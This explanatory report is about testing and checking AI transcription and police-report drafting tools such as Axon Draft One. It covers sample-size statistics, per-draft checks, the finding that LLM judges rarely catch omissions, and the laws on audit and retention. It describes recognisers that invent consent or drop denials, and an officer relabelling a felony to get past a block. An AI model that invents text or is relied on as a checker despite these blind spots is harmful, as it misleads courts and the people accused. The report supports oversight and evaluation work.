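Two people should transcribe each recording independently, without seeing the software's text, because reading a suggested phrase can make listeners hear it. Both should be free to write "inaudible". A third person can listen to the passages where they differ. If the disagreement remains, the passage has no right answer and should be counted separately. If the software gives definite wording for a passage that both people marked "inaudible", that should go in the separate count too, as text the recording doesn't support.

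O'Kane and colleagues used a proposed limit of 0.5% for errors in the reference. A reference with a 3% error rate, like VoxPopuli's, would be useless for deciding whether software gets 1% or 2% of utterances wrong.

The two transcribers should also list the critical utterances before anyone sees the software's output. Otherwise they could easily overlook a denial that the software dropped. The list should cover names and pronouns as well as admissions, consent, allergies and doses. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that recognition errors often affected proper nouns and pronouns, and that even the best transcript had two wrong place names.

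An utterance passes only if the transcript gets its meaning right and attributes it to the right person, identified by role. The agency should score each role separately (officers, suspects, witnesses and interpreters, or clinicians, patients and relatives), since a good result for the officer in a traffic stop can hide a bad one for the driver. It should also score the finished drafts against the same list of utterances, and write the scoring instructions in advance, because changing their wording can multiply the error count.

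### How many critical utterances to test

Suppose that every critical utterance has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong. The chance of finding no errors in *n* utterances is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, set that chance to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

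By the rule of three, if a tester finds no errors in 300 critical utterances, the true error rate is probably below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One error in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a system gets 2% of critical utterances wrong and an encounter contains five, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. At a 1% error rate the chance is 4.9%, so a force that handled 1,000 such encounters a month could have about 49 drafts with a critical error.

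These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in the same recording are not. A siren that drowns out one answer may drown out the next, and if the software swaps two speakers' names, every line they say is attributed to the wrong person. For the same reason, ten correct utterances from one quiet interview are weak evidence of how the system will perform at a roadside. O'Kane and colleagues' results show this clustering. Dragon Medical One made 177 significant errors in 100 transcripts. If those errors had fallen at random, about 17 transcripts would have had none, but 32 did. The varying length of the reports probably explains part of the difference.

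The usual correction multiplies the required sample by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of critical utterances from each recording. The correlation ρ is 0 if utterances from one recording are no more alike than utterances from different ones, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. O'Kane and colleagues needed a similar correction because they ran every recording through eight systems. They estimated a correlation of 0.30 from their orthodontic data and raised it to 0.45 as a precaution. Their figure concerns several transcripts of one recording, so it can only be a placeholder for several utterances in one conversation. With ρ at 0.30, a clean result needs these numbers to support the 1% limit:

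| Critical utterances per recording | Design effect | Utterances needed | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 390 | 195 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 660 | 132 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1,110 | 111 |

Making each recording longer helps less and less. At this correlation, the agency would need at least 90 recordings no matter how many utterances each contained. A tester who finds no errors can't estimate ρ from the results, so the estimate has to come from a pilot that did find some. Recording many different officers or doctors also matters, since one person's voice and habits can affect every recording they make.

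The 300 applies to each group the agency wants to make a claim about. If a test contains only 30 critical utterances from interpreted conversations and the software gets them all right, its error rate on such utterances could still be nearly 10%.

The incidents that Piza and Reid studied averaged 19 minutes. At that length, 132 recordings come to about 42 hours of audio, and two people would each have to transcribe all of it. A police department with 20 officers couldn't do that much work. Departments in the same region that are considering the same product could share one test, and each could add a small check of its own cameras and local names.

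### Setting the limits in advance

Before it sees any scores, an agency should write down which results would rule out which uses. Otherwise it may find reasons to accept whatever scores the product gets, especially if it has already paid for the product.

Requiring no errors in 300 utterances is simple, but it rejects many good systems. One with a true error rate of 0.2% would fail about 45% of the time. If the agency instead tests 775 independent utterances and allows up to three errors, the test costs more but still supports a limit of 1%, and the same system would pass about 93% of the time.

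The limit should depend on the use. A force might let officers search all its transcripts by keyword, allow drafts from quiet two-person interviews, and bar drafts from interpreted conversations or scenes with several people shouting. If a group has too few recordings to test, the agency should bar drafts from that group until there are more.

Current systems would probably fail a 1% limit in the harder groups, since the best one in O'Kane and colleagues' test had a significant error in 30% of transcripts of clear dictation. People's own notes contain errors too, so the agency could score some unaided notes or reports against recordings, using the same list of critical utterances, and require the software's drafts, after normal review, to do at least as well. It should still keep a separate limit for invented admissions, consent and doses, because a draft could omit less than a person does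 but invent more.

### Monitoring and updates

Test results apply only to the version tested, since a new release or a change of hosting can make the transcripts worse. Contracts should require notice of any change to the recogniser, speaker labelling, drafting model or settings. The agency also needs a way to find changes that the supplier doesn't mention, such as running the same few recordings through the product every week. If the transcripts are normally identical and suddenly differ, something has changed. Some products vary from run to run, so the agency should measure the ordinary variation first.

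After any change, the agency can rerun the stored test recordings and compare the two versions one utterance at a time. O'Kane and colleagues did this to judge the effect of adding GPT-5 as a correction step after GPT-4o Transcribe. The step resolved 51 of 89 significant errors but introduced four, including one that changed "malformation" to "malignant". Even when the total falls, someone should examine every new error, because an update that fixes many small mistakes might also start to drop denials. Each retest should include some recently collected recordings, in case the supplier has tuned the product to the old ones.

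Regular checks can catch slower changes, such as new cameras or a different mix of patients. Suppose each month someone checks 50 critical utterances from 50 different recordings, and the agency suspends drafting if three or more are wrong. At a true error rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, there would be only a 46% chance of detecting it in any one month, and about a 71% chance over two months. Checking more utterances each month would detect the problem sooner.

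One confirmed case of the system inventing an admission, or swapping two people's names throughout a report, is serious enough to suspend that use of the system at once, whatever the monthly error count. The agency should then recheck earlier drafts produced by the same version, which it can do only if it recorded the version with each draft and kept the audio.

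## Checking each draft before it is filed

Even a system that passes its test will probably put errors in some drafts. The test can't identify which ones, so a person or a program has to check each draft. The check can find an error only if it uses information that the error hasn't changed. For example, comparing Version B's report with its transcript won't reveal that the word "never" is missing, because it is missing from both.

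### Marks for doubtful words and speakers

Recognisers usually compute a probability for each word they transcribe. The simplest check marks every word below a cut-off in the draft, so that a note reads "takes [unclear: fifty] milligrams". The probabilities already exist, so the check needs almost no extra computation. It works best when the recogniser gave two words similar probabilities, as with "fifteen" and "fifty" over the noise of a fan.

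A confidence cut-off can mark too many words. Suppose 50 words in a 1,000-word transcript are wrong, and the cut-off marks 60% of the wrong words and 5% of the right ones. The reader sees marks on 30 wrong words and about 48 right ones, while 20 wrong words stay unmarked. A reader who sees 78 marks in every transcript will soon start clicking past them. Showing marks only in critical utterances would leave only a few. These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own, separately for calm and distressed speakers, because confidence scores shift with emotion.

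A dropped word has no score, so this check can't flag it. Fluent invented text is also hard to catch because it often scores well.

Speakers need their own measure of doubt. Software could compute one from the voice comparison it has already made, where *x* is the new piece of speech and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two voice groups it most resembles:

$$\text{margin} = \cos(x,g_1)-\cos(x,g_2)$$

If a line has a similarity of 0.62 to the woman's group and 0.58 to the man's, the margin is only 0.04, and the software could write "unknown speaker" instead of choosing. The draft would then have to say "one of them said", which is awkward but accurate. The margin doesn't help when the software has merged two people into one group, because no other group is then a close match for the line.

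The drafting model may drop the marks as it smooths the text. An ordinary program can catch this by comparing the marks in each transcript passage with those in the sentence that uses it, and can block the draft from being filed if any are missing.

### Separate microphones and stored voices

A second microphone in a different place shows who is speaking without any comparison of voices. Suppose the first officer at the domestic call stands one metre from the woman and four metres from the man, and a second officer stands the other way round. By the rule for open air, the difference in level between the two cameras is

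$$20\log_{10}\frac{4}{1} \approx 12 \text{ decibels}$$

The woman's words are 12 decibels louder on the first officer's camera, and the man's are 12 decibels louder on the second officer's. The difference reverses whenever the speaker changes, even if the two people sound alike. The difference also helps when they talk at once, since each camera picks up a different voice more strongly.

Comparing the cameras' recordings works only if their clocks agree, because an error of one second could lead to comparing the man's line with the woman's. Cameras that adjust their own recording level would distort the comparison, and indoor echoes would shrink the difference between cameras. An officer who attends alone has only one camera, so there is no second recording to compare. Telling speakers apart is easier in a clinic, where doctor and patient can each wear a microphone.

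Using several recordings is not enough if the software compares only their words. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how an officer can select recordings from several cameras for one report, but the drafting model works from their transcripts, which don't show how loudness differs between the recordings.

A stored sample of the officer's or clinician's voice is simpler to arrange. The software compares each stretch of speech with the sample and attributes the matching stretches to that person. This can catch a doctor's question credited to the patient, or a transcript that swaps the officer's and suspect's names. It can't separate two people who have no sample on file, such as a patient and a spouse. Poor matching also causes new errors, as it did in the traffic-stop research.

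### A second recogniser

A different recogniser can transcribe the same recording, and a program can send every disagreement to a person. This may catch misheard words, dropped words and invented text. How much it catches depends on whether the two recognisers fail in the same places. If they get shares *e*₁ and *e*₂ of critical utterances wrong, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both get wrong is

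$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two recognisers each get 5% of critical utterances wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 2.6%, which is more than half of the first recogniser's errors. Some of these shared failures would still show up as disagreements, because the recognisers can write different wrong words. At that correlation, the person would have between 48 and 74 disagreements to settle in every 1,000 critical utterances, which is manageable.

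Recognisers with independent errors are hard to find. A siren that drowns out a word will affect both, and two products with different names may run the same Whisper model. Recognisers also make some of the same errors, such as inventing "okay" and "yeah", so two of them could agree on a consent that nobody gave. Barański and colleagues chose clips on which recognisers disagreed, and invented text was common in them. That suggests disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how much invented text goes unnoticed when recognisers agree.

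Transcripts from two recognisers can match word for word and still attribute speech to the wrong person if both use the same speaker labels. To catch these errors, the second system has to separate the speakers independently.

Someone who can listen to the recording should choose between the two versions. A language model choosing from the text alone would tend to pick the more ordinary sentence, which is why text-only correction damaged good transcripts. The person should listen before reading either version, because a suggested phrase can change what people hear.

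### Returning to the sound

If the software keeps the time of every word, it can link each sentence in the draft to the seconds of audio behind it. A reviewer still has to find the errors, but the links make checking fast enough that somebody might do it. For example, a reviewer who followed the link from a false "okay" in a consent to search would hear ten seconds of traffic. Reviewers could also see at once when the drafting model had made up a fact, because there would be no passage to link to.

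Links from the draft to the recording don't help an officer find what the draft left out. Software could also list the stretches of speech that no sentence in the draft uses. Most would be greetings and small talk, but an officer could check them for an answer that matters. The list would still omit speech that the detector classified as noise, unless the software also showed where the recording was loud and the transcript empty.

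If a draft only links to the recording, the reviewer can sign it without listening. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to replay every critical utterance before signing. Playing five utterances twice each, in 15-second clips that include the surrounding conversation, takes two and a half minutes, far less than watching all the footage. The reviewer should write down who spoke and what they said before seeing the transcript's version.

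The main weakness of this check is that the list of utterances to replay may be incomplete. A list drawn from the finished draft leaves out any denial the draft omitted, and one drawn from the transcript is better but still lacks whatever the recogniser dropped. The list should therefore include every critical question as well as every critical answer. If the officer asks "Did you hit him?" and the transcript shows no reply, the reviewer plays the next few seconds and may hear a quiet "no". The officer should also add any lines they remember. Some passages will be too poor for anyone to determine what was said, and the report should describe those words as unclear.

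### A language model as the checker

Another language model can compare the draft with the transcript and report where they differ, and it is cheap enough to run on every draft. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a careful test of such checkers on notes of medical consultations.

The researchers needed notes they knew were accurate, but all 98 of the clinician-written notes they audited from public collections of consultations had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. They listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes against these lists. They then made 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in 202.

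They tried eight designs of checker, which differed in what the model had to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it. They scored each design by how often it rated the faulty note below its correct twin, counting a tie as half:

$$\text{paired score} = \frac{W+T/2}{N}$$

*W* is the number of pairs in the right order, *T* is the number of ties and *N* is the total number of pairs. A checker that guesses scores 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. A checker from the researchers' own production system did no better, scoring 0.89 and 0.52.

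A hospital has no correct version of a note to compare with the draft. When given single notes, the design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, so it barely distinguished them. This is probably because the model can look up an invented allergy in the transcript, but an omission leaves no phrase in the note to look up. Telling the model to look for omissions, asking it eight times and letting an optimising program rewrite the instructions all failed to produce a usable checker.

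The check worked better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues built two versions of this. The first, which used separate steps, flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. It named the missing fact each time and cost about 45 US cents a note. The second used a single prompt that told the model to work in the same order, with room to reason. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes for about 5 cents a note, but returned only a score.

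How the software combined its answers greatly affected how many omissions it found. Each note had about 38 facts to find, so missing one barely changed the average score, which was 0.929 for a note that lacked one fact and 0.953 for a complete note. On a held-back part of the test, the best cut-off on the average found 7.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete ones. Using the same answers, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A police checker should likewise report a missing denial separately, not just include it in an overall quality score.

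These settings did not carry over to commercial scribes. On 261 notes from three of them, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the others. With a cut-off reset on real notes, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. About 15% of the notes in the researchers' three-scribe study had a verified omission. At that rate, the reset cut-off would flag about 94 of every 1,000 notes, 50 of them correctly, and miss 104 notes with omissions. Some of the 44 apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the panel that cleared those notes was strict about what it counted as an error.

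Even these methods almost always missed the omission if the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The single prompt caught four of 57 such notes, and the version with separate steps caught none. That version was also poor at spotting added or altered facts, so it would need a second checker.

The test used the transcript as the truth, which was sensible for studying drafting, but in use the checker inherits every error in the transcript. If the recogniser wrongly wrote "Metformin" over background noise and the note repeats it, the checker will find the drug in the transcript and approve the note. Worse, a fact-listing checker could flag a correct note for leaving the drug out.

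*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) suggests that a checker can do worse with a faulty source than with no source. In the study, language models checked whether cited legal and technical documents were still in force. When the researchers removed some replacements from the official record, the models missed replaced documents that they had caught from the texts alone. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified helped three of the four models recover most of their lost ability to catch these documents, but their earlier false alarms also returned.

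The comparison with transcripts is loose, because those documents still contained clues that a transcript may have lost. Jung and Choi found almost no benefit from warning models that a spoken question might contain recognition errors. A checker that also receives the recording would have the missing information. Correction with the audio did less damage than correction from text for some models, but not all.

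### Versions B and C against each check

In Version B the recogniser dropped "never", so the man appears to say "I touched her". In Version C every word is right, but his "I never touched her" is attributed to the woman.

| Check | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for doubtful words and speakers | Probably missed, since a dropped word has no score | Caught if the two voice matches were close |
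| Stored sample of the officer's voice | Missed | Missed, since neither speaker is the officer |
| Microphones near both speakers | Caught if the nearer one yields "never" | Caught |
| Second recogniser | Caught if it writes "never" | Caught only if it also labels speakers itself |
| Links to the audio | Caught if someone plays the line and "never" is audible | Caught if someone plays the line |
| Replay of critical utterances | Caught if "never" is audible | Caught |
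| Language model with the transcript only | Missed | Wrong speaker missed |

The language model's draft might give a small warning about Version C. If the draft states that the woman "never touched him", a checker could notice that the transcript has "her". But if an officer then restored "her" without playing the recording, the draft would match the transcript more closely and repeat its error.

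Replay does best because any list of critical utterances includes both admissions and denials. Version C is especially easy for a listener to catch, because they hear a man's voice on a line under the woman's name. Version B is harder to catch if radio traffic partly covers the word.

More of the listed checks would fail in a third case, where the speech detector classified the man's whole line as noise and left nothing to mark, link or replay. A second recogniser with its own detector might pick up the line, and so might the other officer's camera. Otherwise, the omission would be caught only if the officer remembered that the man spoke.

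### What a later reader needs

Suppose all the checks fail, and the report in Version B says the man admitted touching the woman. Months later he tells his lawyer that he had denied it. The lawyer can trace the error by comparing each stage with the one before it.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Filed report and first draft | The software wrote the sentence, and the officer left it in |
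| First draft and transcript | The transcript has "I touched her", and the drafting model supplied "admitted" |
| Transcript and audio | The man said "never" |

The audio matters most because the lawyer could use it alone to show that the report is wrong, though not how it went wrong. Without it, the transcript and every draft would agree with one another, and the man would have only his own account to contradict them. To find out whether the same fault affected other reports, a police force has to know which step failed, so it also needs the transcript, its speaker labels and the software version.

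Comparing the first draft with the filed report shows the officer's edits, even without a log of every keystroke. A timestamped log would add some evidence about the review itself, such as whether the officer spent ten minutes or twenty seconds on the text.

### How an officer uses Draft One

Axon's Draft One is the best-documented case of these choices. According to the guide that Axon revised in May 2026, an officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the camera stops recording. The software still can't use what the video shows. It lists files with poor sound but labels them as not recommended. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of the charge, and whether there was an arrest, then chooses a draft length from about 200 to 800 words.

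Next, the software reads the transcripts and suggests details for the officer to add by typing or speaking. This step is a safeguard because the officer can correct a misheard name before the draft exists. But Axon doesn't store what the officer types or dictates, and its log records only that the officer added something. A false sentence in the draft could therefore come from the recording or from the officer's notes, and a later reader may not be able to tell which. In Axon's records system, the model also receives whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields.

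An agency can turn on two safeguards besides the "[INSERT]" statements for missing details. The first adds absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, that the officer has to delete. The second requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words.

Neither safeguard does much to catch plausible errors. An officer can spot an obvious error, such as a mention of a squirrel, while skimming. Changing 10 per cent of a 400-word draft means changing 40 words, and both moved words and text that replaces an "[INSERT]" statement count towards that total. An officer could meet the requirement by filling in an address and a vehicle description without reading the line about the admission.

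Planted errors would tell an agency more if they resembled real ones, such as a wrong speaker or a lost "not". Software testers call this error seeding. If officers find a share *d* of the planted errors and correct *F* real ones, the number of real errors left is roughly

$$F \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

If a force's officers found 60 of 100 planted errors and corrected 300 real ones, about 200 real errors would remain. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The software would also have to remove every planted error the officers missed, or the safeguard would put false statements into police records. Draft One already tracks the references to squirrels it plants as errors, since it won't release the text until they are gone.

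Before copying or submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This standard wording doesn't mention the recording. However, an officer who doesn't use Axon's records system can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for the signature.

The recording and its transcript appear beside the draft while the officer edits, so the officer can easily replay the audio. However, when an agency creates a new type of user account, its users can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recording. An administrator has to change that setting before an officer with that type of account can check whether the man said "never".

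Officers can do some checking at the scene. Axon advises officers in noisy places to repeat back what people tell them, because the camera picks up the officer's voice best. Asking "You're saying you never touched her?" would give the recogniser a second, clearer chance to catch the missing word. If the officer misheard, the question could also put that mistake on the recording, though the man would have a chance to correct it. Draft One supports only English, so an officer who speaks another language should translate aloud. The draft then relies on the officer's translation, and a reader who wants the original words needs the audio.

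By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for any incident with an arrest. Agencies can lift both limits. The log records the officer's answers each time, so a supervisor could see if an officer was blocked and then changed "felony" to "misdemeanor" to get past the block.

### The dispute over auditing

EFF reviewed police records and Axon's manuals and concluded in July 2025 that nobody, including a police chief, had a meaningful way to audit Draft One. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the software had written. EFF also found no way to export a list of everyone who had used the product, so an auditor might have had to open hundreds of individual user logs.

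Whether a police force could find its AI-assisted reports depended on its own rules. Palm Beach County's sheriff required a disclosure in each report, so the office searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and told EFF that they could not produce a list. Axon could find the reports itself, and when the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, the company exported the data for them from its internal records.

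Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to store the original drafts. At a roundtable, an Axon product manager explained that the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. A colleague compared the practice to an officer using a word processor, who doesn't have to save every version. EFF objected that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One's text passes from a company's software to an officer. The objection is a good one, because the reason for wanting the draft is to learn whether the software or the officer introduced an error, and the comparison leaves that out.

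In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Axon responded to an inquiry about Draft One by saying that safeguards make the product's use "visible at every stage". A disclosure and a log can show that an officer used the software, but EFF's main concern was which words came from it, and Axon's response does not address that.

Axon has since changed the product on both points. The 2026 guide describes a report of all Draft One use across an agency, which an administrator can download, and a setting that keeps the original draft. The guide still describes the setting as planned for release in December 2025, but it also lists the resulting report among those an agency can run.

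The setting is off by default and available only in the United States. It saves only the text the officer first reviewed, before any editing. The guide does not cover what happens to a draft the officer discarded before asking for another. An agency can choose to have drafts deleted automatically along with the recordings they came from. If a court order seals part of a case and the agency redacts the narrative, Axon's records system deletes the original draft unless someone has saved a copy.

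EFF's finding that Axon keeps no drafts is therefore out of date for agencies that have turned the setting on, but it still holds for agencies that keep the default.

### California and Utah

California's SB 524 forced much of this change. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)* dates its adoption to 10 October 2025 and its entry into force to 1 January 2026. EFF pointed out at the signing that, as Draft One then worked, police would have to get Axon to change it, save the first draft themselves, or stop using it.

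The enacted text of *California SB 524*, in AGORA, adds section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. Each agency must have a policy requiring AI-assisted reports to name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep both the first draft and a log of who used the software and which footage the report came from for as long as it keeps the official report. Drafts do not count as the officer's statement. The law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or rewrites an officer's dictation.

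In Version B, the first draft would show a lawyer that the software wrote "admitted touching her" and that the officer signed the phrase unchanged, which is a good reason to ask for the recording. But the law only requires the agency to identify the footage, not to keep it as long as the report, so whether the audio still exists depends on other rules. The law also does not mention the transcript.

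An earlier version of the bill would have required keeping every draft and every change the officer made. Amendments in the Assembly narrowed the logging requirements, according to the official analysis, California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). Kate Chatfield, director of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives often become the default truth even when they contain errors.

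An agency that uses Draft One's own storage to comply has to turn on the setting that keeps drafts. If it deletes footage sooner than reports, it also has to leave automatic deletion off, or it will lose the draft too early. Axon warns of this in its guide.

Utah's earlier and less demanding law, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Any record made with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep a draft. The section is now 53-25-902 of the state code, according to Counsel Stack's *Use of generative artificial intelligence by law enforcement* (2026).

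A 2026 Utah bill, SB 205, would have required each law enforcement agency to publish which safeguards its software offered, including planted errors, minimum editing and blocked types of crime, and whether officers could bypass them (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The Senate passed it by 28 votes to none. The House struck out its enacting clause on 6 March 2026, and the bill died (FastDemocracy, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). Two Utah police forces can therefore print the same disclaimer on their reports even if one requires heavy editing and the other requires none.

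### Prosecutors' policies

Because prosecutors depend on the reports, they can set conditions for them without a new law. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, set the strictest condition in 2024, when it refused narratives written with AI help. In a memo quoted by EFF, the office left open the possibility of accepting them later, because it hoped they would become reliable in the near future.

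In California, before SB 524 existed, the Santa Clara County District Attorney took a milder approach by suggesting that police disclose each use of Draft One. Police in Campbell, in the same county, started using Draft One before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. Their records supervisor told staff to expect narratives in a noticeably different format and to pass on any comments from prosecutors.

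EFF urges other prosecutors to follow King County in refusing AI-assisted police reports. Refusal removes the risk posed by fluent drafts, but only if prosecutors can recognise them, and in 2025 some police departments could not identify their own AI-assisted reports. Disclosure makes the reports easy to find but does not correct their errors. A prosecutor who accepts such reports could also ask the police for the time in the recording of every admission, denial and consent that a case relies on, and play each one before filing charges.
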